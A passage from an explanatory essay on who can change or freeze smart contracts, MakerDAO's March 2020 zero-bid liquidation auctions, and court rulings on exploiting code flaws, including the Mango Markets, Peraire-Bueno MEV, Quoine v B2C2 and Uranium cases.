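| A fixed group of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council with a limited mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or other community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

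The last row includes The DAO fork and other cases in which people recovered money that was already frozen, so it does not mean that slow decisions stop thefts better. Half an hour is too slow for many attacks, because a thief can borrow money, exploit a flaw and repay the loan within a single transaction.

Elem and Talmon compare designs by the expected cost of each emergency power. This is the permanent cost of having to trust its holders plus, for each kind of attack, the attack's probability multiplied by the combined loss before containment and disruption to other users. Suppose an attack that drains $1 million a minute has a 1% chance of happening this year. If keyholders would stop it in 30 minutes, the expected loss is $300,000. If a council would need 75 minutes, the expected loss is $750,000. Assuming both cause the same disruption, the council is the better choice only if users'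 greater trust in it is worth at least $450,000 a year. Nobody can measure that trust precisely, and Elem and Talmon treat such figures as aids to thinking.

### How many contracts someone can change

Estimates of how many contracts have been upgraded vary widely with the definition. Qasse and colleagues examined more than 44 million Ethereum contracts and classified 3% as upgradeable. Developers had upgraded only 0.34% of those, about 4,500 contracts. *Proxion* (2024) found 51,925 proxies whose code somebody had replaced, although 99.7% of the proxies it studied had never changed. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* assembled 83,085 upgraded contracts, only 30% of which followed the recognised proxy standards. The count by Qasse and colleagues is probably too low because they searched for recognised patterns in published source code.

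Counting every proxy errs in the other direction. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi and Adams, 2025) reports that proxies made up 14.2% of all contracts by September 2022. Nearly a third of these proxies were a type designed for cheap copying, in which many small contracts share one piece of code at a fixed address, as Parity's wallets did.

Most contracts hold little or nothing, so it is more useful to look at those that hold the most. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined the 500 contracts with the most ether and found that an administrator's key controlled at least 70 of them, which held about 2.5 million ether. The study searched for standard records of upgrades and ownership changes, so it could have missed unusual arrangements. It estimates that such keys control around $200 billion in stablecoins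 (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) and other tokenized assets. The issuer can therefore change the rules for most people who hold digital dollars.

The study mainly concerns the risk that a future quantum computer could work out private keys from public information on the blockchain. It estimates that a fast machine could obtain the keys to those 70 contracts in less than 15 hours. Some of the most valuable keys control accounts that hold almost no ether but can issue tokens, supply prices or pause a lending service. The study notes that councils also provide a temporary defence, because they could freeze a system if an attacker broke the cryptography its code relies on.

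Governments are also interested in these keys. In January 2026 Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. This was Tether's largest freeze, and it used the same kind of control that can stop a thief from moving stolen funds.

### The Cetus freeze

In May 2025, the validators of the blockchain Sui, the operators who approve its transactions, used such a power themselves. An attacker had stolen about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, through a flaw that *USCSA* traces to an open-source library in the exchange's contract. The theft began at about 10:30 UTC on 22 May, according to Cetus's incident report. A little over two hours later, the validators began to refuse anything sent from two of the attacker's addresses. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with two-thirds of the staked currency, so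 validators with slightly more than a third can block it.

The freeze caught $162 million. Most of the rest was already on Ethereum, where Sui's validators have no authority. Returning the frozen money required an upgrade that would move it without the attacker's signature, and Cetus asked for a vote. The Sui Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, abstained. Voting ended on 29 May, a week after the theft, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. The money went to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec. Moving money out of it required four of six signatures.

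Sui's validators froze nearly three-quarters of the stolen money within hours and without splitting the chain, whereas the DAO's investors had waited 33 days for a fork. But the validators acted before anyone voted, and their own stake made up much of the voting weight in the vote that followed. They could also refuse transactions from any address, not only a thief's.

Such powers are fairly common. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains by the exchange Bybit, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with minor changes. VeChain, one of the blockchains listed, objected that its users had approved its blocklist in a vote after a 2019 theft, and that no administrator could freeze accounts alone. This may make little difference to the owner of a frozen account, but it affects how many people an attacker or a government would have to pressure.

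### Contracts that nobody can change

Some developers chose to do without any of these powers. The best-known example is Uniswap, an Ethereum exchange where people trade against pools of tokens. Nobody can pause or replace the core code of its second version, which dates from May 2020. Each pool holds two tokens, and a trade must not reduce the product of the two balances. If a pool holds 100 of each, the product is 10,000. Ignoring Uniswap's 0.3% fee, a trader who pays in 25 of one token can take out at most 20 of the other, because 125 times 80 is also 10,000.

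The rule uses only numbers that the contract records, so it needs no oracle, and nobody has to interpret a word like "emergency". Holders of Uniswap's governance token can switch on a charge that goes to the project, but the code fixes it at a sixth of the trading fee. When the developers want to change anything else, they publish a new version at a new address and leave the old one running. Users decide whether to move, and nobody gains power over money they have already deposited. People have traded through the old pools for years on these terms.

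This is good evidence that irrevocable code can work for a small, self-contained rule, but weaker evidence about more complicated ones. Uniswap's fourth version lets other developers attach their own code to a pool, and in May 2025 an attacker drained a market run by Cork Protocol through code attached this way. Cork's team paused its remaining markets within about an hour. Code can also run for years without incident and still be unsafe. The flaw in Balancer's older pools became known only after the team had lost the ability to pause them, and AI systems now search old contracts for such flaws.

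### Property without an owner, and a mandatory off switch

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the government could not block the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that mixes users' deposits so that outsiders cannot trace the withdrawals. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, used it to launder money, and six users sued. The sanctions law allowed the government to block foreign "property". The court held that these contracts were not property because their developers had permanently given up control in 2020, and since then nobody had been able to alter them or keep anyone else from using them. It also rejected the argument that they were contracts in the legal sense, because there was no second party to make an agreement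 with.

The judges acknowledged the government's concern about money laundering but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling did not protect contracts that someone could still change, so it gives developers who fear sanctions a reason to discard their keys, even if they later need them to fix a mistake.

European law took the opposite approach for a narrow group of contracts. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, and binds those who sell them or deploy them for others. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* lists the requirements as a means of safe termination or interruption, robust access controls, an archive of the code and transactions, and consistency with the underlying agreement. Uniswap and most other DeFi services fall outside the article. The combination is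 sensible, since Parity's library had a means of termination but no effective control over who could use it.

Article 36 is still law, but the European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would delete it. A Council of the EU document on the package includes a section on removing the requirements. Frankfurt School's *Positions on individual provisions* (2026) supports the deletion and calls the article impracticable. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the Council's compromise text was still under negotiation in July 2026.

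## MakerDAO's zero-bid auctions of March 2020

A careful reviewer could have found the fatal mistakes at The DAO and Parity by reading the code. MakerDAO, a lending service on Ethereum, lost several million dollars' worth of ether in March 2020 through auctions that ran as written. The auctions had worked for four months, but they failed on a day when the price of ether collapsed and almost nobody could bid.

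### How a loan works

MakerDAO issues Dai, a stablecoin meant to be worth one dollar. A borrower locks ether in a smart contract called a vault and receives newly created Dai. Nobody checks the borrower's credit, but the ether must stay worth at least 150% of the loan. If its value falls below that, anyone can trigger a forced sale, or liquidation, which carries a 13% penalty.

*Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System* (Kjäer, 2021) describes how the auctions worked at the time. Bidders first offered rising amounts of Dai for all the collateral until someone offered the loan plus the penalty. They then competed by accepting less and less ether for that sum, and the remaining ether went back to the borrower. A bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes.

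Suppose a borrower locks 100 ether at $194 each, the price just before the crash, and takes out 10,000 Dai. The collateral is worth 194% of the loan. If ether drops just below $150, the collateral is worth slightly less than $15,000 and the vault can be liquidated. The auction then has to raise 11,300 Dai.

| | Several bidders compete | The only bidder offers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays | 11,300 Dai | 0 |
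| Winner receives | 75.33 ether | 100 ether |
| Borrower gets back | 24.67 ether ($3,700) | 0 |
| Borrower's loss | $1,300 | $5,000 |
| Effect on MakerDAO | Gains 1,300 Dai | Loses 10,000 Dai |

The borrower keeps the 10,000 Dai either way. After a zero bid, those Dai stay in circulation with no collateral behind them.

The auction code set no minimum price. It relied on competing bidders to raise the price, since a bid of zero for $15,000 worth of ether should lose to even a slightly higher one.

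### The crash of 12 and 13 March

On 12 March 2020, amid panic about the coronavirus, ether fell 43%, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. People rushed to sell, and the transaction fees they offered rose to about seven times what they would be over the following days, according to the software company Consensys. Many borrowers who tried to add ether or repay Dai had their transactions delayed or rejected.

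MakerDAO's price feed was also late. It runs an hour behind the market by design, to give borrowers time to react, and congestion delayed it further. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) blames the late prices for the failed auctions. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) argues that the late prices helped by giving borrowers and bidders more time. Kjäer's data partly support MakerDAO's argument. Over the two days, borrowers rescued loans of about 21.5 million Dai after the market price had put them at risk, while loans of about 18.1 million Dai were liquidated.

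A late price also delays the sale in a falling market. But because the collateral starts at 150% of the loan, ether would have to lose another third of its value before a competitive auction failed to recover the loan. The feed determined when an auction could start, but had no influence on the bids or the price the contract would accept.

The main problem was a lack of bidders. Only four were active, all using automated programs. According to MakerDAO's account, technical problems kept the one run by the Maker Foundation, the nonprofit that supported the service, from placing bids for several hours; another ran out of Dai; and the remaining two began to bid zero or a tiny fraction above it.

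More auctions also made Dai scarcer, because bidders had to pay in Dai and the contract held each leading bid until someone beat it or the auction ended. Borrowers were buying Dai at the same time to save their vaults, and its price reached almost $1.13. According to Kjäer, some bidding programs also offered too low a fee and never checked whether their bids had gone through. Because Ethereum processes each account's transactions in order, one stuck bid could block all later bids from the same account.

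Almost 800 auctions ended between 3 and 4 p.m. on 12 March, at least three-quarters of them at a price close to zero. Bidding recovered that evening and faltered again after 1 a.m. Kjäer counted how many ether auctions raised the full loan and penalty:

| Period | Auctions | Raised the full amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2019 to 11 March 2020 | 626 | 606 | 96.8% |
| 12 and 13 March | 4,094 | 1,210 | 29.6% |
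| 14 to 16 March | 102 | 63 | 61.8% |
| 17 March to 17 November 2020 | 356 | 356 | 100% |

High auction prices on ordinary days may have contributed to the zero-bid auctions during the crash. Outside the two days of the crash, the median auction fetched 97.4% of the market price. This was excellent for borrowers, but Kjäer suggests it left bidders too little profit to keep large amounts of Dai ready for an emergency.

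Someone may also have made the congestion worse on purpose. Kjäer cites an analysis that found accounts flooding the network with transactions whose fees were too low to go through. Some accounts replaced these transactions more than 20 times a minute. The flood distorted the fee estimates that bidders got from their software. MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to tell whether this was an attack. Either way, the zero bids were valid under the auction's rules.

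### Who paid for the free ether

An opinion piece on CoinDesk cites a count of 1,462 liquidations in which the winner paid nothing, with losses of $8.325 million. That sum overstates what borrowers lost, because they kept the Dai they had borrowed. A MakerDAO community member quoted by The Block estimated that borrowers got back up to $2.5 million less collateral than they would have if the auctions had worked perfectly. MakerDAO put its own shortfall at more than 5.4 million Dai, which together with the borrowers' estimated loss comes close to the $8.325 million. Bidders also profited from auctions they won cheaply but not for free. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) calculates that liquidators on MakerDAO made $13.13 million in March 2020.

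Another executable rule covered the shortfall. When an auction raises too little, MakerDAO creates and sells new MKR, the token whose holders vote on its rules. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each. The sale reduced the share that each existing token represented, so MKR holders bore the loss. This gives them a reason to set the rules carefully. These auctions also had few bidders at first. According to The Block's *The Maker Foundation appears to be winning MKR auctions* (2020), the foundation seemed to have won all of the first 33, though it said it had been giving bidders technical help.

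The code had no rule for compensating borrowers, so MKR holders had to decide. The Block's *'Black Thursday' losses spur $28 million class-action lawsuit against Maker Foundation* (2020) reports that holders of about 65% of the voting tokens supported compensation in April. In September, MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Plan Approval Poll* (2020) offered a range of amounts, up to 24.67% of the collateral's value, which is the share a borrower gets back from a perfect auction at the 150% threshold. The borrower in the example above would have received 14.8 new MKR, which the plan valued at 250 Dai each.

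Only 38 holders voted, casting 65% of their tokens against any compensation. CoinDesk pointed out that issuing new MKR to fund compensation would have diluted the voters' own holdings. By contrast, many of the people who decided on the DAO refund in 2016 stood to receive it.

Peter Johnson, a borrower with about 1,714 ether in his vault, sued in April 2020 on behalf of everyone affected, seeking $8.325 million plus $20 million in punitive damages. His case was that the foundation and related companies had promised borrowers that a liquidation would cost at most 13%, although CoinDesk's *$28M MakerDAO 'Black Thursday' Lawsuit Moves to Arbitration* (2020) notes that the figure was not a hard cap in MakerDAO's white paper.

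The case later returned to court, and in February 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed all the claims, according to *Maker Defendants Win Dismissal of ‘Black Thursday’ Class Action* (2023), a notice by the defendants' law firm, Skadden. But the judge let Johnson amend his complaint, and he tried again against one company, according to Blockworks' *Maker firm settles for $1.16M with users liquidated in Covid crash*. That company settled in April for $1.16 million without admitting wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *$1.16 Million Crypto Platform Class Settlement Approved by Judge* (2024). The settlement was about 14% of the $8.325 million, and it left open whether borrowers had been entitled to a working auction.

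### New auction rules

MKR holders could change MakerDAO's rules by vote, and they began to do so at once. On 13 March they voted to extend the ten-minute limit to six hours. This gave rival bidders time to respond, but it also locked up their Dai for longer. Two days later they cut the waiting period for approved changes from 24 hours to four. On 17 March they voted to accept USDC, a stablecoin issued by a company, as collateral, so that people could create Dai quickly. An update that summer limited the debt in auctions at any one time to 20 million Dai.

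In 2021 MakerDAO replaced these auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. *StableSims* (2022) explains that the price feed sets the starting price and that the auction has to restart before the price drops too far. The buyer pays and receives the collateral immediately. According to ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO Liquidations 2.0 Security Audit*, this lets people without capital take part by using a flash loan, which they take out and repay within a single transaction.

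The new design prevents a bidder without rivals from taking the ether for nothing. It also makes the price feed more important, because a late or manipulated price can now distort the sale itself as well as its timing. Kjäer thought only another crash of the same size would show whether the new auctions were more resilient.

### Sklaroff's case for vague terms

More than two years before the crash, Jeremy Sklaroff, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017) that smart contracts would be expensive in such volatile conditions. He reasoned that the more uncertain the future, the more it costs to write a contract that defines what each party must do in every situation, and the more likely those definitions are to be wrong. A vague term postpones that cost. For example, a company that hires a sales agent can ask for "commercially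 reasonable efforts" instead of listing every call the agent should make. If the two end up in court, a judge can apply the phrase to what happened.

Selective enforcement saves money too. In one of Sklaroff's examples, a vendor ships poor goods and makes up for it by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. With an ordinary contract, the two can agree on this by phone. With a smart contract, they need new code unless they planned for the option in the original. Under an ordinary contract, the threat of a lawsuit still protects both sides, but they also benefit from being able to choose not to sue.

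Sklaroff also discusses a dispute between two blockchain companies, Ripple and R3. Ripple had given R3 an option to buy five billion of its tokens at $0.0085 each, in return for help that included negotiating a further agreement. The price rose to $0.20, making the option worth about $1 billion, and Ripple said that R3 had not met its obligations. Code could have delivered the tokens instantly without being able to judge whether R3 had negotiated in good faith.

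Still, many users want enforcement without discretion and are willing to accept its drawbacks. Sklaroff himself accepts that automatic performance reduces the cost of monitoring the other party and can avoid some lawsuits. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* also lists lower transaction costs among the benefits, and Bushansky argues that such contracts make new kinds of transactions possible. MakerDAO, for example, can lend to strangers without asking who they are only because borrowers cannot negotiate their way out of a liquidation. If it had spared them in March 2020, their Dai would have had even less collateral behind it as the price of ether kept falling.

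The auctions support Sklaroff's point about the cost of foreseeing everything. A human auctioneer would not have needed an instruction to refuse a bid of zero for $15,000 worth of ether, and could have postponed the sale until more bidders arrived. The auctions give weaker support to his two remedies. Ethereum's computers could not have applied a term such as "a commercially reasonable price", and MakerDAO eventually solved the problem with a more precise rule. On the day, nobody had the power to halt the sales. The foundation's list of future work included tools for freezing liquidations.

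Borrowers also didn't get all the predictability claimed in the reply. They could work out in advance the price at which they would lose their vaults, but not what the sale would cost them. MKR holders could change the rules, but their vote to lengthen the auctions on 13 March came too late for most borrowers, because most of the liquidations had happened by six that morning.

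## Courts on whether what the code allows is lawful

The lawsuit over MakerDAO's auctions ended in a settlement, but judges in New York and Singapore have ruled more directly on whether people may keep what they gain from a program's flaws.

### The Mango Markets loans

Mango Markets was a DeFi exchange where users could trade and borrow against the value of their accounts. One of its products was a contract whose value rose and fell with the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. An oracle supplied that price from three other exchanges, where few people traded MNGO.

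On 11 October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg put about five million USDC in each of two accounts. One account sold nearly 500 million of the contracts and the other bought them, so he was betting against himself. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges until its price had risen more than tenfold. In round, simplified figures:

| Value of | MNGO at 4 cents | MNGO at 54 cents |
|---|---|---|
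| The buying account | $5 million | $255 million |
| The selling account | $5 million | −$245 million |
| Both together | $10 million | $10 million |

Taken together, Eisenberg's bets had earned him nothing, but the code treated the accounts separately. He could borrow against the winning account's paper profit, while nobody could collect more from the losing account than its deposit. In about half an hour he borrowed over $100 million in currencies that other users had deposited. The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving his collateral worth far less than the loans.

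Days later he identified himself on Twitter and described the trades as "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". Mango's token holders voted to let him keep about $47 million if he returned the rest, and promised not to pursue criminal charges. The deal did not bind prosecutors. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York called it the Justice Department's first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency.

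### Why the judge threw out the verdict

On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. The US Constitution requires a criminal trial to take place where the crime was committed, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York that prosecutors offered. An exchange had detected his trading, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO but failed because of the distorted price. Subramanian held that neither event was part of what Eisenberg had to do to commit the crimes.

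The judge rejected the claim that the trading was innocent, finding ample evidence that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. When a conviction is vacated only because the trial was held in the wrong venue, the defendant can be tried again elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department had to decide whether to prosecute the two charges vacated on that ground again.

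The wire fraud conviction also failed on venue, but Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg on that count as well. Wire fraud requires a false statement about something that matters to the victim's decision, but someone who manipulates an open market may never say anything to anyone. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that prosecutors often respond by arguing that the conduct itself implied something untrue.

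Prosecutors argued that by using Mango's "borrow" function, Eisenberg had implied that he would repay. Judge Subramanian replied that Mango had no terms of service and required no promise of repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the button could as well have been labeled "access collateral". He also found that the platform had "no rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing", as quoted by Venable.

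This is more reasonable than it may seem. A MakerDAO borrower who never repays breaks no promise, because the contract sells the collateral and nobody pursues the borrower for any remaining debt. Users of such services may well understand "borrow" as "take out money and risk losing the collateral". If so, failing to repay is one of the options the service offers.

Prosecutors also argued that pressing the button implied that the collateral was valuable. Subramanian answered that the platform had measured the collateral's "actual value" itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything. This answer is harder to reconcile with Subramanian's view of the manipulation, since the collateral had that value only as long as Eisenberg kept the price up. The two findings are compatible only if it matters who stated the value. The oracle reported a price at which people were trading, and Eisenberg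 caused that price but never reported it to anyone.

### The prosecutors' appeal

The government appealed the acquittal in a brief filed on 22 December 2025. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, prosecutors argued that "borrow" means an intention to repay in plain English, and that the jury had evidence beyond that word. Mango's user guide told borrowers that they must pay interest and keep a measure of their account's health above zero until they had repaid the loan. Prosecutors wrote that the judge had ignored this, and added that fraud does not require a written contract.

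The user guide is their best evidence. After a guilty verdict, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and a jury could reasonably have read the guide as describing an obligation. Eisenberg could answer that the guide described how the software worked, including the point at which it would sell a borrower's collateral.

In the brief, prosecutors also argued that smart contracts don't deserve special treatment. They compared Mango's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could change or pause it, as they did after the exploit.

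No decision from the appeals court had been reported by early December 2026. To restore the wire fraud conviction, prosecutors would have to get the rulings on both venue and falsity reversed. Eisenberg has been serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him.

### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from automated traders in April 2023. The traders were "sandwich bots". When such a bot sees that someone is about to buy a token, it buys first, lets the customer's purchase push the price up, and sells at once. The Uniswap rule described earlier, under which a trade must not reduce the product of a pool's two balances, shows where the profit comes from. Suppose a pool holds 100 dollars and 100 tokens,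 and a customer wants to spend 25 dollars:

| Step | Pays | Receives | Pool afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot buys | 25 dollars | 20 tokens | 125 dollars, 80 tokens |
| The customer buys | 25 dollars | 13.3 tokens | 150 dollars, 66.7 tokens |
| The bot sells | 20 tokens | 34.6 dollars | 115.4 dollars, 86.7 tokens |

The bot makes 9.6 dollars, and the customer gets 13.3 tokens instead of the 20 the same money would have bought without the bot.

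The strategy is safe only if the three trades happen in exactly this order, and the bots relied on a system called MEV-Boost to ensure that. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing the order of transactions.) Many of the validators who add blocks to Ethereum use MEV-Boost to obtain them ready-made:

1. A specialised firm, the builder, assembles a block and sends it to an intermediary, the relay.
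2. The relay shows the validator only the header, a summary that does not reveal the trades.
3. The validator signs the header, which commits it to that block.
4. The relay releases the full contents and publishes the block.

The brothers ran their own validators. They placed eight purchases as bait, and the bots built sandwich trades around them. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that when the brothers' validator received the header, it signed an altered copy in which zeros had replaced the real values of two important fields. Ultrasound, the relay involved, released the block's contents without checking either field. The zeros also made the relay's own copy of the block invalid, so the network rejected it and the brothers could publish a rearranged one.

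In their version the bots' purchases went through, but the brothers then sold tokens instead of buying them. In the example above, if they sell 20 tokens right after the bot's purchase, they receive the bot's $25. The real bots had paid extraordinary prices for tokens that hardly anyone else traded, because they expected to sell them a moment later. At trial, prosecutors showed one bot swapping $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

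Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. They argued in part that the brothers had falsely presented themselves as an "honest validator". Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* opposed this argument, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, later argued in its own brief that the brothers had broken no rule that existed at the time. The bots were also not very sympathetic victims, since they profited from other people's trades. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, an opinion piece, described the jury's problem as deciding who, if anyone, the brothers had defrauded.

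The jurors could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025), and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. On 16 November 2026 she acquitted the brothers on every count. She wrote that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", so they could not be the material misrepresentation that wire fraud requires. She conceded that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost, but called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The money laundering charge also failed because it required proceeds of fraud.

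Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged. Her decision to acquit them ends the prosecution, because the jury had deadlocked and the Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal a judge's acquittal in that situation. In Eisenberg's case, an appeals court that disagrees with Subramanian's decision to acquit him could still restore the jury's guilty verdict.

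### Can a program be deceived?

A traditional view in English law was that a machine can't be deceived, because deceiving means causing someone to believe something false and a machine has no beliefs. This became awkward once machines handled most payments. Parliament addressed it in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a person can make a false representation to a system that responds to communications, whether or not a human is involved.

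In *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) attribute Eisenberg's acquittal to the fact that Mango was automated. Automation was part of the reasoning, since the platform valued the collateral without asking him. But Subramanian's remarks about repayment concern missing rules and promises, which an automated platform could supply. If Mango's software had required each borrower to tick a box promising to repay, that part of the case would have been much harder for Eisenberg, even if no human ever looked at the box.

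A practical test is whether the program would have acted differently if it had received true information. In the Peraire-Bueno case, the relay would have released the block either way because it never checked the two fields. Mango's contract would not have issued the loans if it had received an unmanipulated price for MNGO. Mango's software was therefore misled in the programmer's sense, and the dispute was about whether Eisenberg had made a false statement in the process. Neither ruling depends on the premise that software cannot be deceived.

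Clarke's reasoning makes fraud harder to prove when a program, rather than a person, receives the false statement. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that prosecutors need not prove that a victim relied on a lie, only that the lie could have influenced the decision. A bank clerk who ignores a false statement on a form could still have noticed it, but a program that never reads a field cannot be influenced by it, and anyone can confirm this from the code. If the relay had checked the fields and the brothers had forged values good enough to pass, the case for fraud would have been stronger. On this reasoning, fraud law gives users less protection when a program checks less.

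Other laws may fill that gap, because a person can take property unlawfully without deceiving anyone. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), a man in South Australia had closed his bank account but kept the card. He used it to withdraw $200 from a cash machine that was offline and programmed to pay anyone with a card and the correct PIN. The High Court of Australia upheld his larceny conviction, holding that the bank had not consented to his taking the money just because it had programmed the machine to pay.

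The court distinguished what a program permits from what its owner has agreed to, which are the same under the slogan "code is law". This distinction was easier to make for a bank than it would be for Mango or Ethereum, because the bank had a contract with its customers and had obviously not meant to give money to people without accounts. To bring a theft case over a smart contract, a prosecutor would first have to establish whose consent counted and what those people had agreed to.

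### When two programs agree on an absurd price

The Singapore Court of Appeal confronted a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to keep the exchange supplied with orders. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had changed some passwords without updating the program, it lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. With so few orders left, the loans of two customers other than B2C2 appeared to have too little collateral, so the exchange's software began buying ether for them at the best available price.

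The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from the other orders on the exchange, but when there were too few orders it used a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the market price would have brought it about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

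Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but ought to have known, and behaved unconscionably. But the programs had no knowledge of their own, and no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

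Four of the five judges examined the knowledge and intentions of Maxime Boonen, who had written B2C2's program, because a deterministic program only carries out what its programmer decided. They considered whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades took place, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. The evidence supported neither, as he had included the fallback to protect the firm when there was too little market data to work with. In ruling for B2C2, the majority also held that the buyers had not been mistaken about the price as a term of the contract, only about the circumstances, because they had assumed that the exchange would work normally.

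Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and in his view any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. The law had asked what the other side knew because it had developed for people, who can notice an absurd price while agreeing to it. If both sides leave the trading to software, nobody is in a position to notice, and under a test of knowledge the windfall stands for that reason alone. The majority thought his approach departed too far from the requirement of knowledge.

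Mance's test fits the facts better, since hardly anyone would defend a price 250 times the market rate as a bargain. But the majority's rule lets traders rely on completed trades without worrying that a judge will later find the price unreasonable. It also still allows courts to undo trades in more suspicious circumstances. Someone who programs a bot to bid nothing for ether, as bidders did at MakerDAO, presumably knows that the bid can win only if the auction is failing. A court would still have to identify a person on the other side who was mistaken, which would be difficult in an auction run by a smart contract.

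The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had limited the reasoning to deterministic programs, comparing them to a kitchen blender that saves a cook from mixing by hand. He left open how the law should treat computers that could be said to have minds of their own. The majority's rule could be hard to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, even if the agent has no mind. The agent may choose a price during the trade for reasons that its developer never considered, so the developer's earlier knowledge would reveal little about why the agent made the offer. Mance's test would work the same way for either kind of software, because a court applying it starts from the price and considers what a reasonable person would have thought of it.

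### How far these rulings make code law

In all three cases, the judges considered more than whether the software had permitted the transactions. Subramanian looked for promises and rules outside the code, and Clarke asked whether a false statement had influenced its recipient. The Singapore judges examined a programmer's state of mind, which would be irrelevant if the code were the whole agreement. B2C2 could have lost under the same terms and with the same program if Boonen had chosen his price to exploit other people's errors. "Code is law", the slogan Protos used to headline its report on the brothers' acquittal (Toon, 2026), is therefore not an accurate summary of these rulings.

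The New York acquittals do give some support to a narrower claim, that a service relying on its code alone may get less help from prosecutors when the code fails. Both judges treated the lack of terms of use as a reason not to find fraud. A developer who wants prosecutors' help can write down what users must not do. The DAO's investors had even accepted terms that made the code final, and the letter attributed to their attacker relied on those terms. *Van Loon*, the Tornado Cash ruling, adds little here because it concerned the meaning of "property" in a sanctions law.

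The acquittals also do not settle whether Eisenberg is liable under civil law. Two US regulators and Mango's developer sued him in 2023 in civil cases, which have a lower standard of proof, and not all of their claims depend on a false promise to repay.

A few weeks before Clarke's ruling, another Manhattan jury reached a very different result. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that in October 2026 the jury took about two hours to convict a Maryland man of fraud and money laundering for taking more than $53 million from Uranium, a decentralized exchange. Uranium had copied Uniswap's code and changed a number in one place but not in another, so the check on each trade allowed the product of the pool's two token balances to fall to a hundredth of its previous value. In a pool holding 100 of each token, the code would let a trader pay in almost nothing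 and take 99 of one token.

Before the trial, the defendant argued that the charges were faulty because he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*, but the case still went to trial. His lawyer then told the jury that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. The verdict is therefore better evidence of how jurors judged who did it than of whether they would accept "the code allowed it" as a defence. It does show that someone can go to prison for a transaction that a smart contract accepted as valid.

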